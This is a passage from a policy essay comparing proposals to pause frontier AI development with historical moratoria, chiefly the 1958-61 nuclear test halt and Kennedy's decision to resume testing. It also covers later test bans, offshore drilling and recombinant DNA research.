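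However, a surge of attention is far from majority support for a pause. The employees asked for the means to slow down later if needed, and people worried about AI in September may be more worried about prices or jobs by the following spring.

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, thinks a company on course to destroy the world should stop unconditionally, whatever China or anyone else does. He does not accept the lack of a promise from OpenAI as an excuse. In an earlier post he compared AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and took Amodei to be offering to slow to 50. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, revises the 50 to 85. He reckons that if six more generations of Claude remain before people lose control, 14 extra days for each would add 84 days.

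Supporters call this position SURA, for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". The writer Scott Alexander has argued against it, while Mowshowitz and Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin have defended it. For someone who shares Häggström's estimate of the danger, S is so large that no plausible C or R could exceed it. The AI Futures Project thinks the danger is grave enough for an immediate pause, but would still prefer a slow American restart to an unopposed Chinese one.

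### Where the four views part

Part of this disagreement is about values, such as how much risk of disaster to accept for faster cures, but much of it is about facts that people can check, at least roughly.

Earlier moratoria offer one way to test these views. If they ended mainly because a rival broke them, the evidence favors Johnson and Brose. If governments and companies were already preparing to restart before the rival moved, pressure at home deserves more of the blame. Moratoria that lasted for decades would support the AI Futures Project's view, provided that the activity was as profitable or as useful in war as AI is. Cases where a rival's move and pressure at home arrived together are harder to interpret, because a leader who already wanted to resume would have every reason to blame the rival.

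Investors matter most to the dispute between Karpf and Amodei. If shareholders and lenders punish a company for delay, the race to the top can sustain only a short hold. If they tolerate delay, or even reward caution, Karpf's case for compulsion is weaker. A six-week delay is a weak test, though, because investors who accept it might behave differently after a year.

Employees could push to resume scaling or to keep the hold. They own shares and many of them joined to build powerful models, but they also know the dangers better than most people. Amodei's strategy relies on them to favour careful companies. A researcher who resigns in protest may alarm the public but also leave behind a staff more willing to carry on. The number of employees who sign a letter doesn't show what the others would do.

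The question about rivals has two parts. The first is whether China would keep going, and how much the United States would then lose by holding. Parrack and Brose give different answers because Parrack counts computing power and Brose looks at the speed of improvement. The second is how far fear of China drives decisions in Washington and at the companies. If officials relaxed when the American lead grew and worried when it shrank, that would suggest the fear influences their decisions. If they cited China as a reason for speed whatever the size of the lead, that would look more like a justification for something they wanted for other reasons.

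Elections are a particular problem for a long hold. The whole House is up for election every two years, so a hold of "many years" would have to survive several Congresses and probably a change of president. The AI Futures Project's plan depends on politicians gaining from restraint, or at least not losing by it, at every election. A single election could end the hold if it gave opponents the votes to repeal it.

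Another question is whether a commitment can bind the people who made it. Anthropic itself would judge whether the condition for Amodei's promise to stop had been met. Karpf thinks such promises mean little unless someone outside the company can enforce them. Lifland agrees to the extent that he wants the government to be able to block training and internal use as well as release. He expects officials' decisions to be contested because the science of risk assessment is poor, but he would still rather leave those decisions to officials than to the companies.

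## Why the United States resumed nuclear testing in 1961

In November 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all stopped testing nuclear weapons, and none tested again for almost three years. On 30 August 1961 the Soviet government announced that it would resume. Six days later President John F. Kennedy ordered American tests to resume underground, where the rock would contain the radioactive debris. In March 1962 he announced that the United States would test in the atmosphere too.

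Kennedy blamed the Soviet Union for both decisions. But officials in Washington had been arguing for an end to the moratorium well before the Soviet announcement. The State Department has since published many of their secret memoranda in *Foreign Relations of the United States*, and these can be used to examine how much of the pressure was domestic.

### An unwritten moratorium

Each government said that it would stop testing while negotiators in Geneva worked on a permanent ban, but they signed no agreement and there were no inspectors. On 29 December 1959, with the American commitment about to expire, President Dwight Eisenhower said that the country was free to resume testing but would announce its intention first. From 1960 on, the pause was therefore voluntary, and the president could end it with a public announcement. Glenn Seaborg, the chemist whom Kennedy put in charge of the Atomic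 Energy Commission (the agency that built American nuclear weapons), still assumed in August 1961 that Kennedy would honour Eisenhower's promise to announce a resumption first (*Memorandum from Seaborg to the File, August 23*).

Kennedy had also set himself a loose deadline. During the 1960 campaign he wrote to Thomas Murray, a former member of the Commission, that he would try once more for a treaty and would consider underground tests if he could not get one within a reasonable time. McCloy (1961), Kennedy's disarmament adviser, recalled the letter in an April memorandum that went to Geneva as an *Airgram From the Department of State to the Delegation*. He added that officials had told congressional committees much the same.

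The talks were going badly. On 18 April the American and British negotiators proposed a treaty with 20 inspections a year on Soviet soil, while the Soviet side offered three. The Soviets also wanted the inspections run by a council of one Western, one Soviet and one neutral member, each with a veto. McCloy thought they were trying to keep the talks going until they merged into general disarmament negotiations that summer. The United States would then find it harder to leave a moratorium that nobody could police.

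### How to hide a nuclear test

An explosion in the open air scatters radioactive debris that aircraft can collect far away. To detect an underground explosion, outsiders must rely mostly on seismic waves, which at a distance can look like those of a small earthquake. In March 1959 a scientific panel looked at ways to weaken those waves. Berkner reported in *Memorandum From Berkner to Killian* that the panel considered a specially designed chamber around the bomb the most promising method.

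The method became known as decoupling. A bomb packed tightly into rock crushes the rock around it and sends out a strong wave. If the same bomb hangs in the middle of a very large cavity, the hot gas spreads out before it reaches the walls and pushes on them more gently, so less energy travels through the ground. Suppose a cavity cuts the signal to a hundredth and the signal is proportional to the size of the explosion. A 20-kiloton bomb, roughly the size of the one dropped on Nagasaki, would then produce the same signal as a 0.2-kiloton bomb packed in rock. The drawback is that someone has to excavate an enormous hole and get rid of the rock without attracting attention.

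This claim strongly influenced the debate in 1961 because nobody could refute it. If American instruments found no Soviet tests, either there were none or Soviet engineers were good at hiding them. At a National Security Council meeting on 2 May, Kennedy said that the government might announce that it had evidence of Soviet testing. According to Seaborg's journal, reproduced in the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the meeting, Allen Dulles, the director of central intelligence, replied that he could not exclude underground tests but doubted that the Soviets would run the risk. The Air Force disagreed with him.

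### Who pressed for resumption

The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, wanted to resume testing early and without an announcement, according to their official history, Walter Poole's *The Joint Chiefs of Staff and National Policy* (2011). In the spring they suggested passing off any test that foreigners detected as an explosion for earthquake research. Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defence, agreed that testing should resume but doubted "the wisdom and practicality" of the disguise in an open society. The plan would also have broken Eisenhower's promise to announce any resumption in advance.

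Robert McNamara, the secretary of defence, was nearly as keen, and his reasons went well beyond Soviet cheating. He told senior officials in May that better warheads could save tens of billions of dollars. McNamara, in *Letter From Secretary of Defense McNamara to the President's Adviser on Disarmament*, gave his full case on 28 July:

- Testing could lead to pure fusion weapons, which need no fission explosion to set them off.
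- Lighter warheads would suit missiles on submarines, trucks and aircraft, which an enemy would find harder to destroy.
- Tests would show how nuclear explosions damage incoming missiles, which mattered for building defences and for getting past Soviet ones.
- Proof tests would confirm that new weapons worked.

McNamara proposed 44 tests over about two years, after six months of preparation, at a cost of about $465 million excluding the nuclear material. He also stressed the Berlin crisis, in which Soviet leaders were threatening Western access to the city. The United States had said it would not accept an uncontrolled moratorium forever, and he thought this was a good moment to prove it. He even argued that American tests would make a treaty more likely, since a moratorium without inspection gave the Soviet Union no reason to accept inspectors.

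The two weapons laboratories, Los Alamos and Livermore, had their own interest in resuming tests. In 1958 a government working group had warned that the laboratories would deteriorate during a halt. Its conclusions, published in the State Department series, said the speed of the decline would depend on how long the halt lasted and whether staff believed it was permanent. Weapons designers may leave if they can't test their designs. In January 1961 a general at the Commission asked for plans to be ready within three to six months for about half a dozen important tests, while giving no impression that testing was imminent. His letter appears in notes on the Commission's files in an online archive run by ICAAD, a human-rights organisation. On 20 June the directors of both laboratories, Norris Bradbury and John Foster, briefed the commissioners on the case for testing. The next day the subject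 came before the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, the powerful congressional committee that oversaw the Commission.

Seaborg was more cautious than the laboratories, but he got the moratorium loosened before it ended. Scientists could already set off nuclear explosions in the laboratory equivalent to up to ten pounds of TNT. Seaborg asked for a limit of one ton, about 200 times as much, and Kennedy agreed on 8 August. The Commission could say these experiments were not tests, and Seaborg pointed out that the Soviet Union might be setting its own limit for such experiments much higher.

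The public also favoured resumption, with supporters outnumbering opponents by about two to one in a Gallup poll that summer. This majority gave Kennedy political cover if he chose to test, but it did not stop him from waiting. The scientific panel that advised him in July complained about press statements that were "technically highly misleading" but revealed a great deal about American programmes, so some of them presumably came from insiders.

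### What the Panofsky panel told Kennedy

Kennedy had asked Wolfgang Panofsky, a Stanford physicist, to lead a review of the technical case. The panel included Bradbury, Foster and Hans Bethe, a leading supporter of a test ban, so its members started with different views. Its conclusions, which Kennedy heard in preliminary form on 21 July, appear in the State Department's *Report of the Ad Hoc Panel on Nuclear Testing*.

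The panel did not know whether the Soviet Union had tested since 1958. Some activity looked suspicious but had other possible explanations. The Soviets could very likely hide a few underground tests in the kiloton range. They could also try to hide larger tests, but at greater expense and with more risk of detection. A large secret programme would also give ordinary spies more to find.

The panel judged that if neither country tested, the United States would keep some technical superiority for a while. If both tested, they would probably reach about the same level fairly soon. If only the Soviet Union tested, in secret, it could move ahead in as little as three to four years of extensive work. McNamara and the panel disagreed about whether the United States would gain from testing by both sides. The panel thought the country would probably lose its lead. McNamara expected roughly equal progress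 but thought the same advances would be worth more to the United States, because it relied on being able to survive a first strike and hit back.

The panel judged that none of the proposed tests was so urgent that "a reasonable delay" would be critical. But it thought that American military progress would slow in the long run if the United States alone stopped testing. The argument for eventually resuming tests therefore remained largely intact, even though there was no need to hurry.

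The Joint Chiefs attacked the report, saying its estimates of Soviet capabilities were "subject to gross error". McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, called the Chiefs' paper "very bad" in *Memorandum from Bundy to President Kennedy, August 8* (1961). He found a memorandum by General Maxwell Taylor, then Kennedy's military adviser, much more significant. Taylor wanted to resume testing at once unless there were compelling political reasons not to. Bundy suspected him of a common fault in professional soldiers, that of thinking more about what their own side could do with a new weapon than about what the enemy could do with it.

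When the National Security Council discussed the report that day, the two camps were closer than their papers suggested. General Lyman Lemnitzer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, did not object to a reasonable delay, though he said everything depended on the definition, and he added that the Chiefs were not then asking for tests in the atmosphere. Harold Brown, who had run Livermore before he became the Pentagon's head of research, thought the technical case for testing was stronger than the panel allowed. But Brown (1961) conceded in *Letter From the Director of Defense Research and Engineering* that a few more months would probably make little military difference. He wanted underground tests "as soon as it is politically expedient".

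Kennedy asked his advisers to narrow their differences over the intelligence, but they could not. The Chiefs still saw a "strong possibility" of secret Soviet tests, the CIA still had no evidence of any, and the panel remained uncertain. But Lemnitzer, Dulles and Jerome Wiesner, who was Kennedy's science adviser and one of the people in the government most sceptical of testing, all agreed that the United States needed to resume testing within a reasonable time.

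### The case for waiting

McCloy's April memorandum had set out objections to resuming tests as well as arguments in favour. The first country to test would be blamed for restarting the arms race, even if it tested only underground. Other countries would find it easier to justify their own tests. The Soviet Union, which was behind in several fields, could catch up without having to hide its tests.

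Kennedy and Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, had misgivings about abandoning the moratorium, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. Adlai Stevenson, the ambassador to the United Nations, openly opposed testing. In May, Wiesner argued that the military benefits were so far off that political considerations should determine when to resume. George Kistiakowsky, who had been Eisenhower's science adviser and sat on Panofsky's panel, thought the Soviets hoped the United States would test first and give them an excuse to do the same.

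Most of these people wanted to delay resumption rather than rule it out. Kennedy's own plan also put off testing without ruling it out. He discussed it with his chief negotiator, Arthur Dean, on 27 July, and Bundy (1961) recorded it the next day in *Memorandum by the President's Special Assistant for National Security Affairs*. Members of Panofsky's panel would brief the Joint Committee, and Kennedy would then announce that Dean was returning to Geneva in August for "one last try". If Dean made no progress, Kennedy would announce that "Soviet folly" had made a treaty impossible and take the matter to the United Nations. At some point he might quietly authorise preparations for tests no earlier than 1962.

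Bundy then asked Seaborg for a detailed list of preparations and how long each would take, with as little publicity as possible before the UN session closed in November or December. In that request, *Memorandum from Bundy to Seaborg, August 8*, Bundy (1961) wrote that the president did not want to be in the position of requiring preparations, so the initiative was "coming from you". Kennedy and his advisers met again on 17 August. In *Memorandum from Dean to McCloy, August 18*, Dean (1961) advised against any announcement while he was in Geneva or the UN was sitting, but did not object to a private order to prepare.

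### From the Soviet announcement to Kennedy's order

The Soviet news agency TASS broadcast the announcement at 7 p.m. Washington time on 30 August. American intelligence had picked it up in advance, and the White House replied by about nine. The next day Kennedy met the National Security Council and congressional leaders. In a statement that The American Presidency Project (1961) reprints, the White House called the Soviet move "atomic blackmail" and said Kennedy was confident that American weapons were "wholly adequate" for defence.

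If the weapons were adequate, there was no military reason to hurry, and Kennedy did not hurry at first. Stevenson (1961), in *Memorandum by the Ambassador to the United Nations*, proposed several weeks of diplomacy to convince as many governments as possible that the Soviet Union was in the wrong. When he heard that evening that McCloy's office was pressing for an announcement of American tests, he telephoned Rusk and said this would be a big mistake. Stevenson said the Soviet decision was "not a blow; it is a bonanza". Rusk replied that those at the day's meetings had decided against an announcement, and that he expected none for a week or so. Stevenson's plan still called for American tests in the autumn unless the Soviet Union gave in.

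The first Soviet explosion came on 1 September. On 3 September Kennedy and Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister, offered Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, an immediate ban on tests in the atmosphere. The offer required no inspectors and gave him until 9 September to accept. On 5 September American instruments detected a third Soviet test.

Bundy telephoned Rusk to say that the president had run out of patience. Bernau (1961), who took notes for Rusk, recorded in *Memorandum of Telephone Conversation* that Bundy said Kennedy "feels his flank needs to be guarded by this". Rusk preferred to wait until the next morning, after delegates from the non-aligned countries had left a conference in Belgrade, and to announce preparations rather than tests. But the White House released the order to resume testing at five that afternoon, four days before Kennedy's offer to Khrushchev expired.

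Bundy didn't say which flank he meant, though critics in Congress and the armed services are the obvious candidates. Kennedy gave Macmillan a wider explanation the same day, in a letter sent as *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in the United Kingdom*. Kennedy (1961) wrote that he had to show "both our friends and our own people" that the country could meet its needs. He thought the gravest danger at that time was to seem less determined than Khrushchev.

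The first American test, a small one in Nevada, followed on 15 September. McNamara had said in July that important tests would take five or six months to prepare, so this one served partly as a signal.

### Back into the atmosphere

Kennedy's order of 5 September did not authorize tests in the atmosphere, and he assured Macmillan that he had no plans to hold any soon. Pressure to hold them began almost at once. Underground tests suited the slow development of small battlefield weapons, but the Joint Chiefs wanted to learn how a nuclear explosion high above the earth would disrupt radar and radio, and how far away it could destroy a missile. On 29 September they recommended atmospheric tests, which they had not been requesting seven weeks earlier.

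Wiesner told Bundy in *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for Science and Technology* that no requirement for such tests was critical, and quoted the Panofsky panel in support. McNamara's July programme had included ten tests in the air, on the surface or underwater, but he gave them a lower priority than the rest and was willing to drop them for political reasons. He rated six further shots at very high altitude or in space as important.

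The Soviet series of at least 45 explosions was much larger than anything the Americans had expected to answer. On 30 October it included a bomb of about 50 megatons, the largest in history. Members of Congress criticised the Joint Chiefs because the United States had nothing like it. Lemnitzer had to explain to the Joint Committee that existing American warheads could already destroy any target, and that the Soviet bomb was useful mainly for terror. On 27 October, advisers to the Atomic Energy Commission had urged a quick American test in the atmosphere, which they thought feasible before the Soviet series ended on 31 October, according to notes in the ICAAD archive that summarise their letter.

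Kennedy announced preparations on 2 November but would review each proposed test personally. He would allow a test in the atmosphere only if it would provide important information that could not be obtained any other way, military need outweighed the harm from fallout, and the designers had kept fallout to a minimum. Later that month a committee under Seaborg proposed at least 27 tests. The committee considered testing above ground "essential to any substantial future progress" in much of the technology, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the proposal, and thought Soviet advances had made it more urgent. Kennedy approved the list on 1 December, but only for preparation.

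Practical problems also slowed the restart. In 1958 the Joint Chiefs had asked the government to keep the organisation that ran the Pacific tests, but the government disbanded it. The company that made cables for the test sites had stopped making them and needed months to supply more.

Analysts who studied debris from the Soviet explosions concluded that some Soviet results seemed to go beyond American technology. The Joint Chiefs told the Pentagon on 22 December that atmospheric tests were now "imperative", and that a treaty would be against American interests however many inspections it allowed.

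Kennedy also needed British help because he wanted to use Christmas Island, a British possession in the Pacific. Macmillan did not think the West had to match every Soviet test, and he asked for detailed reasons. He eventually agreed, on condition that Kennedy tie the announcement to a new disarmament proposal. The plans kept growing, and when Kennedy added tests of complete weapons in late February, Macmillan replied "in for a penny in for a pound", according to the notes to *Letter From President Kennedy to Prime Minister Macmillan*.

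Kennedy announced his decision on television on 2 March 1962, and the explosions began on 25 April. By early November the United States had carried out 36. Kennedy remained uneasy about the tests. According to a memorandum of an April meeting, everyone except the president seemed to feel that radiation in milk was "no real problem". He also refused to let the Air Force fire a long-range missile with a live warhead from California, because an accident might have scattered radioactive material there.

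A committee from the two weapons laboratories later re-examined the evidence from the 1961 Soviet tests and found that the first review had significantly overestimated Soviet capabilities. The belief in a Soviet lead, which had helped to make American tests "imperative", was at least partly mistaken.

### Did Soviet action cause the decision?

Kennedy told Macmillan that his decision to test "became inevitable as soon as the Soviets resumed testing". Good evidence supports this account and suggests that he had not been looking for an excuse. The July plan provided only that he "may" authorise preparations. McNamara, who wanted to test, described the final decision as open. On 8 August Bundy still thought that Kennedy could choose between early 1962 and a date a year or two later. After the Soviet announcement, Kennedy waited almost a week and offered a partial ban.

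The other possibility is that Kennedy would have resumed testing anyway and Khrushchev only settled the date. The best evidence is the plan, which already contained an explanation of why the talks had failed before Dean had gone back to try again. The agreement among Lemnitzer, Dulles and Wiesner in August is further evidence. Minutes of the 8 August meeting also record Kennedy's remark that the country "should clearly resume testing fairly soon", despite the difficulty at the UN. The State Department's *Memorandum of Minutes of the 490th Meeting of the National Security Council* prints them with a note that Bundy drafted them on 5 September, the day Kennedy gave the order. Bundy may therefore have made the president sound more decided in August than he was.

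Even without that remark, underground tests in 1962 look likely, but it is harder to show that pressure at home was the reason. The people who pressed hardest nearly always argued from what the Soviet Union might be doing in secret, and the failure at Geneva was partly a Soviet choice. The National Security Archive (2003), a research group that publishes declassified records, attributes the end of the moratorium to pressure for testing on both sides of the Cold War. That seems right, but the Archive doesn't say how much each side contributed. The American documents contain little direct evidence of domestic politics, mainly the care taken over the Joint Committee, the remark about the flank, and Bundy's comment to Kennedy in August that he doubted the president needed any help with the national politics of testing.

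The rule C + R > S helps separate the two decisions. C is the harm at home from holding off on tests, and R is the feared gain to rivals. S here includes the chance of a treaty, goodwill abroad and, for atmospheric tests, the benefit of avoiding fallout. The numbers are invented, and the rows marked "no Soviet tests" describe events that did not happen.

| Decision | C | R | S | Comparison | Result |
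|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underground, July 1961 | 4 | 2 | 7 | 6 is less than 7 | Moratorium continues |
| Underground, 5 September 1961 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 8 is more than 3 | Resumption |
| Underground, early 1962, no Soviet tests | 5 | 2 | 5 | 7 is more than 5 | Resumption |
| Atmosphere, 5 September 1961 | 4 | 3 | 9 | 7 is less than 9 | No tests |
| Atmosphere, March 1962 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 11 is more than 8 | Resumption |
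| Atmosphere, March 1962, no Soviet tests | 3 | 2 | 9 | 5 is less than 9 | No tests |

For underground tests, the Soviet announcement mattered mostly because it reduced S. The main reason to wait had been that the first country to test would take the blame, and the Soviet Union had now taken it. R hardly needed to change, and Kennedy could not have learned much about Soviet warheads from three explosions in five days. Without the Soviet tests, S would probably still have fallen, but more slowly, once Dean had returned without an agreement and the UN session was over. The third row depends on that guess. If Kennedy had found a reason to keep talking in 1962, as leaders often do, S would have stayed higher and the moratorium might have lasted longer.

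Soviet action probably did cause the second decision, to resume testing in the atmosphere. In August 1961 the Joint Chiefs weren't asking for atmospheric tests, and fallout gave Kennedy a reason to refuse them whatever the Soviets did. It took a long Soviet test series, and an alarming analysis of it, to raise R far enough. The Joint Chiefs and the Commission's advisers were pushing in the same direction, and Soviet action also changed what they asked for. The fear that raised R was greater than the later evidence justified.

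### The treaty of 1963

After the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, Kennedy and Khrushchev both wanted an agreement, but the argument over inspections continued. The American draft of March 1963 called for seven inspections a year. The Joint Chiefs thought it had too many loopholes. By then McNamara had come to support a complete ban. He thought that the United States was ahead, that a ban would preserve its lead, and that a little Soviet cheating would do no critical harm.

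In July 1963 Khrushchev refused all inspections. The negotiators in Moscow turned to a draft from the previous summer that banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and underwater, but allowed them underground. Each country could watch for the banned tests from outside the others' territory, so the draft did not require inspectors. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty on 5 August.

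Kennedy's officials had worried about the Senate throughout the negotiations, and he sent several senators to Moscow for the signing. Rusk and Averell Harriman, who had negotiated the treaty, assured the Joint Chiefs that it did not restrict the use of nuclear weapons in war. Taylor, now chairman of the Joint Chiefs, did much to bring the others round. They gave their support on the understanding that the government would adopt four safeguards:

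- A continuing and vigorous programme of underground tests.
- Modern weapons laboratories with enough work to attract and keep good scientists.
- The facilities to resume tests in the atmosphere promptly if the Soviet Union broke the treaty or national security required it.
- Better means of detecting violations.

The safeguards seem to answer complaints from the moratorium years, when the laboratories had feared losing their people, the military had lost its test organisation and its supply of cable, and nobody could be sure what the Soviets were doing underground. Kennedy promised in a letter to the Senate's leaders that September to carry out the safeguards. General Curtis LeMay, the head of the Air Force, told senators that he would probably have opposed the treaty if the government had not already signed it, and the physicist Edward Teller argued against it to the end. The Senate approved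 the treaty on 24 September by 80 votes to 19.

In August 1963, before the Senate had voted on the Limited Test Ban Treaty, the Pentagon and the Atomic Energy Commission were already preparing underground tests of higher yield. The United States went on to carry out more tests after the treaty than before it. The treaty did little to restrain new weapons, but it did limit fallout, and the United States has not tested in the atmosphere since 1962.

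Kennedy won over opponents of a test ban by letting them carry out most of the tests they wanted underground. A similar bargain over AI might stop the largest training runs while protecting the laboratories' research. That could concede too much, since by Eli Lifland's estimates, delaying training achieves very little while research continues.

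## Other moratoria: which ended, which lasted and why

The moratorium of 1958 to 1961 broke down, but studying only breakdowns would make every moratorium look doomed. Of the five cases below, one has lasted since 1992, one ended as its organisers had planned, when safety rules replaced it, and three gave way to pressure.

| Hold | Dates | Legal form | Who pressed to end it | Trigger | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
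| Soviet nuclear tests | August 1985 to February 1987 | Government declaration | Armed forces and arms industry | First American test of 1987 | Tests resumed |
| French nuclear tests | April 1992 to September 1995 | President's decision | Jacques Chirac and his supporters | Chirac's election | Six tests, then a permanent stop |
| American nuclear tests | Since autumn 1992 | Act of Congress at first, presidential policy since 1998 | Some officials and advisers of Donald Trump | None so far | No nuclear explosion by October 2026 |
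| US offshore drilling | 1981 to 2008 | Clause in yearly spending laws, with a presidential order from 1990 | Republicans, oil companies, many voters | Record petrol prices before an election | Ban lapsed, but no lease sales off the Atlantic or Pacific coast in the next ten years |
| Some recombinant DNA experiments | July 1974 to February 1975 | Voluntary request by scientists | Researchers who wanted to get back to work | Agreement on safety rules | Work resumed under graded rules |

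### An offer that Washington refused

Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, stopped nuclear testing on 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, and invited the United States to join him. Ronald Reagan's administration declined because compliance would be hard to verify, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gorbachev Extends Nuclear Test Moratorium Till Jan. 1*. The United States kept testing, but Gorbachev renewed his moratorium several times.

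American analysts who followed the Soviet media saw signs of unease about the moratorium. Their report of 20 August 1986, now among the Reagan Library's *USSR* papers, quotes a general who said that a country that stops testing while another continues "falls significantly behind". A prominent commentator praised the moratorium on television but was "not very sure that our military comrades are happy about it". Gorbachev twice used televised speeches to answer citizens who had written that the moratorium was risky. The analysts had only public statements, but because the press was controlled, even those suggest that senior officials had doubts.

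Secret papers from that December are more direct. The defence minister, the commander of the missile forces and three other senior officials told the Communist Party's Central Committee that the United States had carried out 23 tests during the moratorium and that waiting longer "might cause harm to our security". Their memorandum, the Wilson Center's *Proposal on the Expiration of the Unilaterial Soviet Moratorium on Nuclear Testing* (1986), is mostly about how to resume without losing the goodwill the moratorium had earned. They proposed that the Soviet Union wait for the first American test of 1987, test about as often as before, and offer to stop again whenever Washington did. They also recommended announcing this late in the week, when Western news coverage was heaviest. A draft decision, the Wilson Center's *Communist Party of the Soviet Union Central Committee Resolution* (1986), gave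 the defence ministry and the arms-industry commission a week to propose tests.

An American test in 1987 was almost certain, so the condition delayed the Soviet restart only slightly. The United States tested on 3 February and the Soviet Union on 26 February.

American behaviour had not changed throughout, so it does not explain the timing. Gorbachev was losing hope of persuading Reagan, and each further American test strengthened his generals' case. He had made some progress. In 1986 Moscow let American scientists set up seismometers near its main test site, which weakened the argument that a test ban could not be verified. That August the House of Representatives voted to cut off funding for all but the smallest American tests, though it dropped the demand before Reagan and Gorbachev met in October.

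The AI Futures Project wants an American pause partly to show Chinese leaders that the United States is serious. Gorbachev's moratorium on nuclear testing is probably the nearest precedent, and it isn't encouraging, since the United States didn't join in the almost 19 months it lasted.

### A new president in France

According to the Federation of American Scientists, President François Mitterrand suspended French nuclear tests on 8 April 1992 and renewed the suspension several times. In 1994 he predicted that his successors would not resume testing. Jacques Chirac won the presidency on 7 May 1995 and on 13 June announced a new series of eight tests.

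Chirac had opposed the suspension since 1992. During the campaign he said he would consider lifting it after consulting experts, according to the Los Angeles Times (1995). No rival had forced him to resume testing. The United States, Russia and Britain had stopped, and of the five long-established nuclear powers only China continued.

The deadline set by a coming test ban mattered more. Negotiators in Geneva hoped to finish the worldwide treaty in 1996, after which France would have no further chance to test. Chirac argued that the last explosions would supply data for computer simulations, which would allow France to sign the treaty, according to Kimpa Vita Press' *France's final nuclear tests in the South Pacific*. France therefore had a reason to test before the ban, and AI companies that expect a legal limit on training might likewise start their largest runs early.

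The tests led to protests around the world and a boycott of French goods. Before the first test, France had pledged that the series would be its last and accepted that the treaty should cover every nuclear explosion (The Moscow Times' *France Says Nuclear Tests Will Be Last*). The sixth test, on 27 January 1996, was six times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb (*Fifteenth anniversary of France's last nuclear test*, by the CTBTO, which monitors the ban). Chirac then called off the remaining two. Strategic analysts thought the political damage almost certainly exceeded the military gain (The Moscow Times' *Nuclear Test Costs Dwarfed Benefits*).

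Outsiders cannot easily tell whether French engineers needed the data, but France kept its side of the bargain. It signed the treaty in September 1996, closed its Pacific test site and has not tested since.

### The American moratorium

Congress imposed the American moratorium on nuclear testing against the wishes of President George H. W. Bush. In June 1992 the House voted 237 to 167 for a one-year halt, according to the League of Conservation Voters (LCV). The Senate went further on 3 August, by 68 votes to 26. The LCV's *Nuclear Testing Ban* lists the terms as nine months without tests, then up to 15 safety and reliability tests over the next three and a quarter years, and none after 30 September 1996. Congress put the moratorium in a spending bill to protect it from a veto, according to Green Left, an Australian socialist newspaper. The bill also funded a giant particle accelerator in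 Texas, Bush's home state, and he signed it a month before an election.

The law asked the president for a plan to reach a worldwide ban by the same date in 1996. Senator Jim Exon, one of its sponsors, said a ban was within reach if the United States showed leadership (Los Angeles Times' *9-Month Halt of Nuclear Tests Voted by Senate*). The next president, Bill Clinton, extended the halt in July 1993 (National Nuclear Security Administration's *Clinton Extends Moratorium on Nuclear Weapons Testing*). China tested a nuclear weapon that October. Clinton ordered preparations for American tests but never held any of the 15 the law allowed.

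The law also provided that the American prohibition would end if any foreign state tested after 30 September 1996, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025). India and Pakistan tested in May 1998. The following year the Senate rejected the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty by 51 votes to 48. Since 1998 the moratorium has therefore depended on presidents' choices, because neither the old law nor a ratified treaty requires it. No president has resumed testing, even though North Korea has tested six times.

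### How stockpile stewardship works

In the 1950s the laboratories had feared that they would lose their scientists if testing halted, and the 1963 safeguards had included a promise that they could keep testing. In 1993 Clinton had to offer them something other than tests. His *science-based stockpile stewardship* programme pays the laboratories to keep old warheads reliable without exploding them. Engineers take apart sample warheads to look for decay and replace ageing parts. Physicists use powerful computers to model explosions, and check the models against new experiments and records from the country's 1,054 past tests.

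The experiments closest to a nuclear test are *subcritical*. In a nuclear explosion, splitting atoms release neutrons that split other atoms. Physicists call the average number of further splits that each split causes *k*. If *k* stays at 0.9, one split leads to ten in total (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10), and the reaction dies out. If *k* is 2, each generation is twice as large as the last, and 80 generations release as much energy as thousands of tonnes of TNT. A subcritical experiment squeezes plutonium with ordinary explosives but keeps *k* below 1, so scientists can measure how the metal behaves without setting off a self-sustaining reaction.

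The United States had carried out 34 of these experiments by May 2024 and planned to reach three a year by the end of the decade. The laboratories' directors must also assess every year whether the weapons remain safe and reliable. This gives the people with the strongest interest in testing a regular opportunity to say they need it, but they have not done so. Frank Rose, who helped run the NNSA under President Joe Biden, told Axios (*Why the U.S. stopped testing nuclear bombs*, 2025) that the laboratories now understand the weapons better than they did at the height of testing.

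Stewardship was expensive. For 2026, the NNSA requested $4.2 billion for the research programme that includes it, $1.1 billion more than the year before. This spending let the laboratories keep their jobs, their best equipment and their standing. A halt that simply closed the Nevada test site would have faced much stronger opposition.

### Trump's order of October 2025

On 29 October 2025, hours before he met Xi Jinping in South Korea, Trump posted that he had told the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis", because other countries had testing programmes. ExecutiveGov, a trade publication, cited a Reuters report that the order could be worth billions of dollars to contractors. Some people close to Trump had wanted this for years. Officials in his first administration discussed a test in 2020, and some supporters thought it would help in arms talks with Russia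 and China.

The order went to the wrong department, since nuclear tests are the job of the National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the Department of Energy. Within days, Energy Secretary Chris Wright described the planned tests as "noncritical explosions", which test parts of a weapon without a nuclear explosion (Bloomberg's *Trump Official Signals No US Nuclear Test Blasts Planned For Now* (2025)). He did not expect explosive nuclear testing to resume (McKenzie's *Trump Order to ‘Start’ Nuclear Testing Raises Questions for DOE* (2025)). Senators split largely along party lines, according to the Exchange Monitor, a newsletter on the nuclear-weapons industry.

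A quick test would have been difficult anyway. The NNSA would need 24 to 36 months to prepare a full underground test and six to ten months for a simple one. It would spend much of that time complying with safety and environmental rules, though a president could declare an emergency and waive them. The delay gives other officials, Congress and foreign governments time to object. OpenAI, by contrast, restarted frontier training six days after it announced a pause.

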